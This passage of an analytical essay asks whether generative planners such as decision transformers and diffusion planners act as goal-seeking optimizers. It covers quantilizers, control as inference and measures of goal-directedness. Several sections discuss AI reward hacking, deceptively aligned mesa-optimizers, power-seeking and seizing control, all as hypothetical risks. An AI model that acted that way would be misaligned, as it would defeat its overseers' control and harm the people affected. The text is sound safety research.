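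*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* applies similar reasoning to the worst case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would therefore very likely not take control and then cause or allow extinction. This argument is strong for a system that only imitates, but weaker for a planner given a target return, because operators sometimes ask a decision transformer for a higher return than any in its training data. No recorded person achieved that return, so the recordings don't show how someone who did would act.

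Keeping these agents safe limits their ability. Marks expects them to reach the upper end of human performance and not go much further. The online decision transformer is an attempt to do better. Once the system is competent, it also trains on recordings of its own runs. Marks expects new behaviour to spread slowly, because the model still gives a newly discovered trick a low probability, though the same post gives reasons why the change might be sudden. Given enough time, the system could come to treat broken vases or deception as both normal and rewarding. Designers could slow this down by always drawing, say, half of the training data from the original human recordings. They would still need a task for which people can demonstrate safe behaviour, even if incompetently. Tending a kitchen probably qualifies, but managing a power grid may not.

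The more accurately the model reproduces human behaviour, the safer it should be and the less it explores. A less accurate model takes more actions that no person would have taken, which may help it improve faster but also removes part of the reason to trust it.

Marks describes these arguments as sketches and lists several ways they could fail. One is that unfamiliar inputs might cause unfamiliar behaviour. As a partial answer, Marks notes that the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures when people typed gibberish, and that GPT-3 continued nonsense with normal-looking text. But a normal-looking response is safe only if it suits the situation. A picture of a cat is harmless when the prompt is gibberish, whereas a robot that pours coffee as usual when there is no cup will spill it.

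Harmful behaviour may also be statistically close to harmless behaviour. An honest report and a deceptive one can differ by a few words, so a model could match human writing very closely and still get those words wrong.

A network might imitate people by learning a human-like model of the world and planning three actions ahead in it. A change in its inputs might then make it plan four actions ahead, though Marks doubts that these plans would look very odd to people. Even so, such a network would be selecting actions for their consequences, and perhaps searching internally as well. The claim that it only imitates describes what training rewards, not how the network chooses actions. If the recorded people were pursuing goals, the most accurate way to imitate them may be to work out what would achieve those goals, just as imitating a chess player well requires finding good chess moves.

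Marks also says that generative modelling leaves many inner alignment problems unsolved, including deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers. The likelihood of such optimizers may depend on the type of network. The cat analogy doesn't address them, because it concerns what the model samples when it has learned the right distribution. A deceptive network would produce the same samples until conditions changed.

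### Unrealistic plans and unwanted plans

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used a similar analogy with faces. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks that learn to generate faces don't leave out noses. So the complexity of human values need not stop a network from learning them. Critics replied that the danger comes after learning, when someone searches for whatever the network rates highest. The image such a network rates as most face-like probably wouldn't look human.

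Some defenders of diffusion planning say their systems never take that step. A diffusion planner combines a generator, which models plausible trajectories, with a recognizer, which scores how well a trajectory fits the request. In Diffuser, the recognizer is the network that predicts return. A larger generator with more training data produces more realistic plans, and a better recognizer steers more accurately toward the request, but neither improvement pushes plans toward a bizarre extreme.

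These defenders accept that giving the recognizer too much weight produces strange images, and plans that score higher but are less realistic. They regard this as a badly chosen setting, and say an unrealistic plan simply fails, like the robot's route through the wall. They worry more about a strong generator with a weak recognizer, such as an image model that is asked for a happy child and returns a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse. They would guard against this by improving the recognizer along with the generator and testing plans in simulation. Networks recognized images very well long before others could generate them, which gives these defenders some hope that judging plans may also be easier than producing them.

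Engineers, though, often deliberately put extra weight on the request by setting classifier-free guidance above 1 to get better results than ordinary conditioning gives.

Critics say all this holds only within the training distribution. An image model learns which images go with which descriptions, and nothing guarantees a sensible result for a description unlike any in its data. Even for ordinary requests, people often have to reword a prompt several times. Errors also matter less in image generation. If a face generator fails once in a million attempts, its developers lose nothing and can correct it, but one bad action by a powerful system could be impossible to undo. A low average error rate does not limit the damage that action could do.

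People also can't judge plans as well as they judge faces. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a face, but a bad plan can look good. A recognizer trained on human judgments will learn the mistakes in those judgments, and retraining it on more judgments of the same kind won't correct this.

Critics point out that a model of what people would do has limited ability, because it only produces plans people would think of and makes human mistakes too. Defenders answer that the generator can instead learn from trajectories that a learned world model simulates. That would remove the limit, but also the reason Marks gives for expecting normal plans, which is that the sampled cat looks normal because the training images show normal cats. A generator that learns from everything a world model can simulate produces plans that are realistic only in the sense that they are possible, and many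 possible plans would be disastrous. Even learning from people isn't entirely reassuring, since a person might try to build a machine that maximizes expected utility.

Critics also argue that diffusion is much worse than tree search at finding rare plans with very high value. Tree search explores branching sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. It also exploits errors in a learned world model because it optimizes so hard. Defenders of diffusion reply that tree search won't scale to very general planning. If the critics are right, diffusion planners are safer than tree search largely because they optimize less.

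### An observation that would separate the two sides

The defenders' claim that strong guidance produces harmless failures is testable. They expect it to produce plans that the robot can't carry out, whereas the critics worry about plans that the robot carries out successfully, with results nobody wanted.

The reweighting formula can produce plans that are realistic and still exploit errors in the return network. Suppose the return network for the coin maze has two faults. It gives a high score to slipping through the corner of a wall, and it scores a shiny tile as if it were five coins. No recorded run goes through the wall, so an accurate behaviour prior gives that route almost no probability, and it stays unlikely despite its high score. But one recorded run in a thousand crosses the tile and collects nothing else, while all the others pick up exactly one coin. The tile runs get a weight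 of e⁵, about 148, and the others a weight of e, about 2.7, so about 5% of the sampled plans cross the tile. If an engineer doubles the strength of guidance, which squares both weights, about 75% do.

So the behaviour prior protects well against tricks that are missing from the data, but much less against tricks that are merely rare. The critics are right about this, and the defenders' corpse example suggests that the defenders would agree. How closely a trained network follows the formula is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives the defenders some support, because choosing among generated plans worked better than optimizing plans against the model. But choosing the best of 100 plans is light selection, and Liu and colleagues did not look for unwanted plans that work.

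One experiment Marks proposes could be adapted for this. It uses a small simulated garden where an agent should water tomatoes but can cheat by putting a bucket on its head. Marks would give an agent recordings of proper watering, train it online, and see whether the cheating appears gradually or suddenly. For a diffusion planner, an experimenter could include a few recordings of the bucket trick, use a recognizer that rewards it, then raise the guidance strength in steps and execute the plans. More plans that can't work would favour the defenders, and more successful cheating would favour the critics. Repeating the test without the bucket recordings would show whether the planner can put the trick together from familiar movements. Retraining the recognizer between rounds would test the defenders' remedy.

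### Objectives that end with the episode

Another argument for the imitation view is that a generative model's training loss covers one episode at a time, such as one text or one trajectory. Training doesn't reward the model for making its next episode easier, so it doesn't directly train the model to gather resources or influence its operator for the sake of later runs.

This is good evidence against goals that last from one run to the next, but not against goals within a run. A maze robot that reaches the charger on its fifth move can use the extra moves before the run ends. The argument is less reassuring when runs are longer.

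Diffusion planners may also be a harder case than models that generate one token after another. A sequential model only has to predict what comes next, whereas a diffusion model has to repair noise anywhere in a trajectory. A strong diffusion model might become good at working out what a distant outcome requires of present actions, then do this in situations far from its training data and pursue the wrong goal there. One reply is that a diffusion model's objective, like a sequential model's, only trains it to reproduce its training distribution within the current episode, but the worry is about how the network generalizes. Hubinger and colleagues' example of a robot in a maze with blue doors shows how a network trained on one objective can pursue a different one in new situations.

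The contrast with sequential models is doubtful in any case. The decision transformer, trained only to predict the next action, learned to pick up a key for a door two rooms away. The return label in its input carried information about the distant reward.

### Prediction without action

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases a research plan on the idea that a system can understand the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper describes agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that explain the available data, and another answers questions by giving the probability that something is true or will happen. Scientist AI could help researchers design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating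 the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

They expect this system to become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability for each question, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. The decision transformer has a similar property when its actions are discrete. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each action followed a given history and return-to-go in the recordings. In situations that the recordings cover well, a perfectly trained network matches these frequencies, so it can't shift its choices toward a goal of its own. In other situations the loss doesn't determine the network's behaviour, so two networks could do equally well in training and behave quite differently.

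However, Bengio and colleagues treat imitation of humans as a possible source of dangerous agency, and they want a system that explains human behaviour instead of copying it. Even a network that only imitated human goals and ways of thinking could surpass people, because many copies could run in parallel and exchange information very quickly. Such a system could be a serious danger if it had an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation or ordinary moral flaws. This is a good objection to the argument that no human has ever taken total control, because the historical record covers only people with human abilities, who could not run as thousands of copies.

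Bengio and colleagues also take precautions in case agency emerges in a system meant only to predict. They would isolate the training objective from the real world, avoid persistent memory, and use a prior that favours honest theories without hidden agendas. Even without a hidden goal, a system's predictions can influence events, as when an election forecast changes the result. To address this, they would ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

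A generative planner can't work with that last remedy in place, because the robot follows a trajectory only when the planner has generated it. The network may well be a pure predictor, as the imitation view holds. But the complete system includes the loop that sets the target and carries out the actions, and that system changes the world in ways that depend on the target. The instrumental convergence argument doesn't depend on where in the system the selection happens, so it can still apply even if the network only predicts.

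Bengio and colleagues also suggest ways to make agents less dangerous, such as narrowing their knowledge and limiting what they can do and how far ahead they plan. Today's planners mostly have these limits already. A maze robot with such limits would be harmless even if it did pursue goals, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about whether it does.

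## The case that conditioning on a goal is already optimization

A strict enough filter is a way of optimizing, so requesting a return can optimize even if, as the imitation view holds, it only filters the recordings. If an operator accepts only the highest possible return, only the best trajectories remain, and a robot that follows them moves just as a return maximizer would, even if its network has learned only to predict. Opponents of the imitation view therefore ask how strongly the complete system selects for return, and can also cite a theorem that equates one common form of sampling with maximization.

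### Control as inference

The mathematics is older than the planners. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows how to turn the problem of choosing actions into one of working out probabilities. The trick is to add an imaginary observation O_t to every time step, which is 1 if the step was "optimal". Levine sets its probability to

P(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

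where r is the reward. This is a valid probability as long as no reward is above 0, which a designer can ensure by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. Now suppose every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ with return R(τ) is

p(τ | every O_t = 1) ∝ p(τ) · exp(R(τ))

This is the reweighting formula from Diffuser, with exp(R) as the request. In Levine's basic version, p(τ) reflects only how the environment works, and all actions are equally likely beforehand. A generative planner's prior also includes the habits of the robot whose behavior was recorded. Levine notes that these habits can go into the reward instead, so the planner behaves as if it earned a little extra reward for usual actions.

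To get from whole trajectories to single actions, Levine works backwards from the last step and computes how probable it is that the rest of the run will be optimal, given a state and an action. The logarithm of that probability behaves like a value estimate. In a deterministic environment it obeys

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

with s′ as the next state and the sum running over actions. The first equation is a Bellman backup, the step that the decision transformer leaves out. V is a softened maximum, close to the value of the best action when that action is far ahead of the others. So anyone who computes these conditional probabilities exactly is doing ordinary optimal control with a slightly blurred "max". A decision transformer doesn't do this calculation, though training may give it similar probabilities.

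Conditioning on success no longer matches optimal control when outcomes depend on luck, because it then favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the resulting risk-seeking behaviour as an artifact of exact inference. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change.

### The same policy as a maximizer

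The reweighted distribution is also the solution to a maximization problem. The *KL divergence* KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It measures how far a distribution q departs from p, and it is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a designer wants a high expected return but charges the planner for departing from the behaviour prior p:

J(q) = E_q[R] − (1/β) · KL(q‖p)

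A larger β makes departures cheaper. The q that maximizes J is

p*(τ) = p(τ) · exp(βR(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the definition of p* gives R = (1/β) · [log(p*/p) + log Z]. Putting this into J, the terms in log p cancel and leave

J(q) = (1/β) · [log Z − KL(q‖p*)]

The log Z term does not depend on q, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p*. So sampling in proportion to p · exp(βR) gives the policy that maximizes expected return minus the penalty. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof, using β for what is 1/β here. When all actions are equally likely under p and the environment is deterministic, the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness, and as β grows the policy approaches one that maximizes expected return alone.

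J is also a standard objective in reinforcement learning, where the penalty keeps a model near its starting point. In an appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks uses the theorem to connect sampling with exponential weights to fine-tuning on J. A planner that used the first method and a model trained with the second would behave identically if both worked perfectly. Anyone who thinks the fine-tuned model pursues reward but the planner doesn't needs a reason to treat them differently. That reason could be a difference in their internals, which the theorem doesn't cover.

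The theorem's proof also shows that almost any policy q maximizes J for the reward R = (1/β) · log(q/p). This is Shah's construction in a new form. For example, a planner that imitates the recordings with no request maximizes J for a reward that is equal everywhere. Maximizing J therefore can't by itself show that a planner has a goal. The theorem is more informative when the operator supplies R, because it can then be used to predict how the behaviour will change when R does.

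### Satisficers, quantilizers and best-of-N

Marks distinguishes exponential weighting from two milder ways of asking for a high return. An operator can request a fixed return that would be good enough, which makes the planner resemble a *satisficer*, a chooser that looks for an acceptable result instead of the best. Or the operator can request a return in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far, which makes the planner a *quantilizer*.

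Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), begins with the problem they address. A maximizer told to make money on the stock market may crash the market if nobody thought to penalize that in its utility function. A quantilizer takes a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them, and picks at random from the top fraction f, ranked by expected utility. It therefore seldom does anything that is very rare in the base distribution.

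Taylor's cost bound makes this precise. Picking from the top fraction f multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/f. Let c be a cost that the designers forgot about, which may be zero but never negative. Then

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/f) · E[c under the base distribution]

If the recorded robots do an average of $1 of unnoticed damage per run, a planner that picks from the top tenth averages at most $10, even if nobody knows what the damage is. A maximizer has no such bound, because all the damage could come from the one action it prefers. *When to use quantilization* restates two more of Taylor's results: no other strategy gives a better guarantee for the same increase in probability, and none achieves a higher expected utility. The essay adds that a system which picks the single best action for utility and familiarity combined is not protected, because that action may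 be the harmful one.

The guarantee assumes that the forgotten effects are only bad. If they can also be enormously good, the recorded average may look fine because good and bad effects cancel out. A quantilizer might then keep the bad effects and lose the good ones, so only pure imitation is safe in that case.

The bound also weakens when a system chooses repeatedly. A robot that picks each of 20 moves separately from the top tenth can make a harmful sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for this that is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. But most generative planners choose a new plan after every move, so a bound for one plan doesn't cover the whole run.

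MIRI mentions a different weakness of satisficers. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because that can be a very effective way to get an acceptable result. A quantilizer probably won't, as long as building a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution.

In practice, engineers often use *best-of-N selection*, in which they sample N plans and keep the one with the highest score. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this as a way to approximate a quantilizer. A plan must be among the N samples to be selected, so its probability of selection is at most N times its probability in the prior. The best of 100 samples therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a plan that a quantilizer picks from the top hundredth.

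### Three plans

Suppose a larger coin maze offers three plans. An ordinary one makes up 90% of the behaviour prior and collects 1 coin. A skilful one makes up 9.9% and collects 2. The third makes up only 0.1%. It visits the charger first and uses the extra moves to collect 10 coins. How often the robot goes to the charger depends on how the planner samples:

| Method | Ordinary plan | Skilful plan | Charger plan |
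|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Condition on a return of exactly 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample from the top tenth | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Keep the best of 100 samples | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% |
| Condition on a return of exactly 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The top tenth of the prior consists of the two better plans, so conditioning on it gives the charger plan a probability of 0.001/0.1, or 1%. The best of 100 samples is the charger plan if that plan appears among them, which has probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Under exponential weighting, the charger plan has a weight of 0.001 · e¹⁰, or about 22, out of a total of 25.2, which gives it a probability of about 87%.

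The numbers also illustrate the theorem. With β = 1, the exponentially weighted mixture has an expected return of 8.89 and a penalty of 5.67, so J is about 3.23. Always taking the charger plan gives a return of 10 and a penalty of 6.91, so J is 3.09. Imitating the prior gives a J of 1.11.

All these methods are "planning by sampling", and they range from very weak optimizers to one as strong as a maximizer. Small changes in settings also matter. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the charger plan's share to about 8%, while raising it to 2 increases the share to more than 99.99%. With ordinary conditioning, the strength of the optimization depends on the return the operator requests. An operator who asks a decision transformer for the best return in its training data is trying to make it optimize strongly. The operator therefore partly decides whether a charger route wins despite being rare in the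 recordings.

Marks explains that a decision transformer could do exponential weighting without a new kind of network. A program would draw a return r with probability proportional to p(r) · exp(βr), where p(r) is the frequency of r in the training data, and then condition the network on r. In the three-plan maze, it would draw a return of 10 about 87% of the time. The code that chooses the return would do the optimizing, and the network would still only imitate runs with that return.

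Real planners only approximate these distributions. Choosing a first move with exact exponential weights requires the average of exp(βR) over all the ways the run could continue, but return networks usually predict the average of R. For example, a robot might face two doors that were used equally often in the recordings. The left door always leads to 2 coins. The right door leads to 10 coins if the robot then takes an unusual series of turns, which happened in 1% of the recordings that used that door, and otherwise to none. With β = 1, exact weighting makes the right door about 30 times as likely as the left. Exponentiating the average return instead makes the left door about 7 times as likely as the right.

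*Q♯* (2025) proves that this kind of gap matters for language models. Two earlier methods reweighted a model's outputs by the average reward the model would earn if it continued as before. In the paper's example, one of them fails to maximize expected reward even as the penalty for departing from the original model approaches zero, and it also departs from that model more than necessary. The trajectory transformer's predicted return-to-go is the same sort of average, so that planner may miss rare, excellent routes that it should take according to the theorem.

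### Where a diffusion planner does its optimizing

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. They searched for the best combination, then changed one component at a time. One comparison covered three ways to get high-return plans: guidance by a separate return network, as in Diffuser; classifier-free guidance, as in Decision Diffuser; and sampling without guidance, followed by selection.

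The unguided version generates N plans from the robot's current state, with no information about reward. A second network, trained on the same recordings, predicts the future reward for each plan, and the program keeps the plan with the highest prediction. An inverse dynamics model then supplies the first action. This method did best overall in two kinds of maze, one for a moving point and one for a simulated four-legged robot. It did slightly worse than classifier-free guidance in a kitchen, where a robot arm had to complete several tasks.

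With selection, the best system averaged 83.2 on the four-legged robot's mazes, compared with published averages of 13.3 for Diffuser and 3.0 for Decision Diffuser. Selection accounts for only part of that difference, because the system also used a transformer and planned in longer time steps. The comparison that changed only the sampling method is better evidence.

A diffusion planner can perform very well even when its generator does not optimize for reward. The generator proposes plans from the behaviour prior, and a short piece of ordinary code compares their predicted consequences. The complete system therefore selects actions for their consequences, which is the first condition for both risk arguments. Like the trajectory transformer's beam search, this selection step is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer. In a guided planner, by contrast, the optimization is spread over all the denoising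 steps.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the kitchen result arose because most of the kitchen recordings are mediocre, whereas the maze recordings contain plenty of nearly optimal behaviour. Selection can only choose among plans the generator proposes. In the three-plan maze, 100 samples miss the charger plan nine times out of ten, but guidance might reach it. If this hypothesis is right, engineers have most reason to use stronger forms of optimization where the recordings contain few good examples, which is also where imitating the recordings offers the least useful protection.

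### One reward hack in 10,000 episodes

The online decision transformer continues to train on its own runs, and Marks expects it to adopt newly discovered tricks slowly. A commenter on the post expected the opposite, arguing that because the network learns a model of its environment, one successful reward hack could be enough to change its strategy. The commenter compared this to an experiment in which psychologists move the reward in a T-shaped maze to the other arm and let a rodent find it there once. A rodent that plans using a mental model of the maze then goes straight to the new place, while one that acts from habit keeps going back to the old one for a while.

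Marks replied with an example in which the system remembers 10,000 episodes, one of which contains a hack with a far higher reward than the rest, and the operator asks for a reward in the top 5%. That range covers 500 episodes, and 499 of them contain no hack. A network that always hacked in response to this request would predict those 499 very badly, so training should only slightly raise the probability of the actions in the hack. Marks added that even if the network plans internally, it should plan to act in a way typical of episodes with the requested reward.

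The commenter doubted that the network could identify the top 5% of episodes, because its weights don't store a list of past ones. If rewards had looked like a bell curve around 100 and one run earned 10,000, it would be reasonable to infer that the bell curve was wrong, and the system would immediately start aiming for 10,000. Asking for a moderate score might not help either. Honest play could land above or below the target, whereas a hack that gave full control over the score could hit it exactly. The instrumental convergence argument would then apply to a satisficer too, since a system trying to make a mediocre score as certain as possible would have a reason to seize control.

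Marks thought these objections rested on a misunderstanding of the method. An online decision transformer keeps a store of past trajectories and trains by predicting them, so ordinary code can read the top 5% from that store without relying on the network's guess. More importantly, the commenter assumed that a network with a target of R tries to maximize the probability of getting R, whereas Marks said it tries to imitate past episodes that got R.

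Marks is right about what the training process rewards. A network that fitted the 10,000 episodes perfectly would hack in about 1 of 500 runs. But this low rate depends on the request. Marks accepts that the argument is weaker under exponential weighting, where a reward of 10,000 against 100 would outweigh everything else at any ordinary β. The planner could also start hacking immediately if the operator asked for the highest reward on record, assuming the network had learned to reproduce the single example of the hack. The commenter's prediction therefore fits planners given very high requests better than it fits the quantilizer Marks prefers.

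Gradual change may also be quick. If the system kept requesting the top 5% and replaced all 10,000 episodes with new ones each round, the number of hacks would grow from one to about 20, then 400, then 8,000.

The disagreement over what the network "tries" to do is harder to settle. Where recordings are plentiful and outcomes don't depend on luck, behaving like episodes that got R reliably gets R, so both descriptions predict the same actions. Their predictions differ for rewards that few or no recordings reached. The training loss barely constrains the network's behavior in those cases, and a network that had learned how actions lead to rewards could respond to the target as the commenter feared. A different commenter proposed a test using NetHack, a dungeon game that is still very hard for AI systems trained in this way. Researchers would add exploits that the real game lacks, first train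 a model on human games, and then see how readily it finds and uses the exploits.

### Turning a language model into a utility maximizer

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* takes the argument further by describing how to turn a sequence predictor into a utility maximizer. A transformer is trained on sequences of actions, states and rewards, then used to predict the total future reward after each action the agent could take. A program carries out the action with the highest predicted reward. The essay treats the decision transformer, which doesn't compare actions, as a faster and somewhat less effective shortcut. It concludes that the resulting utility maximizer can be expected to seek power in all the ways that instrumental convergence predicts.

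The recipe produces a system that chooses actions for their predicted consequences, but those predictions may be poor, as noted in a long comment on the essay. For example, an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill might have a model that wrongly predicts that reaching for the ten will bring nothing. The agent then always takes the five, so it never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. The usual remedy is to train the model on data from an agent that sometimes acts at random. The random wandering in the coin maze would provide such data, while recordings of experts who always took the best route might not. Another problem raised in the comment is that an action can be a sign of a good outcome without causing it.

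The conclusion about power-seeking doesn't follow from maximization alone. A program that compares every action will send the robot to the charger only if the model predicts more coins from going there. If some recordings include the charger, the model can learn this directly. If none do, the network has to infer the charger's usefulness from other data, and no sampling method can supply that information.

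## The view that goal-directedness is a measurable matter of degree

Marks and the commenter would have predicted the same actions in many situations, yet they disagreed about what the planner's network "tries" to do. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, having a goal means behaving in a way that the goal predicts well, so beyond those predictions they may have nothing to disagree about. A planner can then have a goal to a greater or lesser degree, which we can measure by testing how well the goal predicts its behavior.

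### The intentional stance

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, summarizes Dennett's three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* applies the laws of physics, which works well for a rock sliding down a slope. The *design stance* assumes that a thing works as its designers intended, as most people assume about their computers. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

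Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well that stance predicts behavior. The result may differ between observers. In a comment on the post, Shah gives the example of Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They would not need to attribute goals to humans, although the patterns that people describe as goals would still exist.

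Not everyone thinks goals come in degrees. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to how an output contributes to later success. Generative planners are not agents by that rule, but the decision transformer is hard to classify because its return labels record what followed each action.

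### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the intentional stance into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. An experimenter starts with a utility function U that the system might be pursuing. For every average utility the system could attain, there is a model policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. The experimenter finds the model policy that best predicts the system's actual choices. The score is how much better it predicts them than a guess that all actions are equally likely:

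MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, n is the number of available actions, and π_β is the model policy, which gives higher probability to actions with a higher softened value, of the kind Levine's equations produce. The parameter β sets how strongly the probabilities depend on that value. At β = 0 the model policy chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the best action. Because β can take any value, a system that pursues a goal clumsily can still get a positive score.

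In their example, a mouse can go toward some cheese or away from it, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also gives this choice a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50, while for a coin toss it is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went toward the cheese, the best model policy would give that choice a probability of 100%, so the average would be 0 and the mouse would score 0.69.

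MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties:

- Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. A simpler measure with β fixed at 1 would rate the perfect mouse as more goal-directed if someone merely doubled the utility of cheese.
- A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0. The maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, because they offer more evidence.
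- The score is 0 for any outcome that the system cannot affect.

The constant in the first property may be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score.

They tested the measure in a small grid world where a robot has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff by the wind. When the goal was a single square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. When they enlarged the goal to four squares, the score fell to 18.9, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the robot is aiming at it. They also used a neural network to find the utility function over positions that best fitted the robot's behaviour. That score stayed between 32 and 35, because the robot always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal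 described its behaviour better.

The search has to exclude utility functions over the robot's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's construction makes every policy optimal.

### Agents, devices and training processes

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) estimates the probability that something is an agent from its movements. A "device" in the paper's grid world follows a table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of four balloons, with some errors. The paper uses Bayes' rule to compare how well the two kinds of description predict a recorded path. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, and one that went straight to a balloon had a probability of about 99.9% of being an agent. A triangle that took 66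 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because no simple table explained its path. The paper also discusses the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without search, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than its millions of weights. A decision transformer could be an agent in this sense without ever comparing two actions.

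*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents causally, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider, even if "it wants to stop the water" describes its behaviour well. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method, which looks only at actual behaviour, could misclassify such a rock. By their own test, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents either, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt. The training process does adapt, so it can be an agent. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the result depends on which variables the experimenter labels as "mechanisms", and that two versions of essentially the same mouse can be classified differently.

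Under the causal test, a generative planner adapts to a change in what its actions do only if it is retrained and has a high target. Suppose engineers reverse a maze robot's controls, so that the command for left moves it right, then record new random wandering and retrain the planner on it. The wandering robot still issues each command equally often, so a planner that only imitates it behaves as before. But a decision transformer with a target of three coins learns to issue the opposite commands, because those now come before three coins. Without retraining, neither network adapts.

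Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure the ratio between how often a policy results from finding an optimal policy for a random reward function and how often it results from drawing a policy at random. If a maze allows 1,000 policies and one of them is the optimal policy found for 3% of reward functions, its ratio is 30. For larger problems, they train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. In small artificial worlds, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed put, which policies found for a reward did less often. The classifiers did less well in a simulated taxi game. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings hardly changed. They describe the taxi results as inconclusive.

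They also note that random policies may be too easy to distinguish from highly coherent ones, and suggest baselines that fall between the two. The choice of baseline matters even more for a planner whose training data already contains a pattern.

### Scoring a planner

MacDermott and colleagues did not test generative planners, but the cheese example can be worked out by hand for one. Suppose a planner has learned from recordings in which mice went to the cheese 80% of the time. If nobody steers it with a request, it samples from its behaviour prior, so its mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time and the planner scores 0.19.

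A second planner is trained on recordings of mice that went to the cheese only 20% of the time. Its operator uses exponential weighting to make each cheese run count four times as much, which raises the probability of a cheese run to 50%. This planner scores 0 because its mouse is now equally likely to go to the cheese or not, even though the operator has moved its behavior far from that in the recordings.

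The scores come out this way because the measure compares each planner with a uniform chooser, one that takes every action equally often. An experimenter could compare it with the behaviour prior p instead. The model policies would then be p · exp(βU), rescaled to add up to 1, which are also the policies that maximize expected utility minus a KL penalty for leaving the prior. In a one-step choice like this one, the new score is the KL divergence between the planner's choices and the prior. For the second planner it is

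0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22

The imitator's score falls to 0, so the order of the two planners reverses. Three further cases show how the baselines differ:

| Planner | Goes to the cheese: prior → actual | Score against a uniform chooser | Score against the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the recordings | 80% → 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
| Weights cheese runs by 4 | 20% → 50% | 0 | 0.22 |
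| Weights cheese runs by 4 | 80% → 94% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Weights cheese runs by 4.75 | 5% → 20% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 20% → 100% | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Compared with a uniform chooser, the mouse whose rate of going to the cheese rises from 5% to 20% seems to avoid cheese, even though its operator has been weighting its choices toward the cheese the whole time. Neither score measures how strong that weighting is. It is equally strong in the second and third rows, but the third mouse already went to the cheese so often that its behaviour could not change much. The fitted β measures the strength better, and it is the same in both rows when the prior is the baseline.

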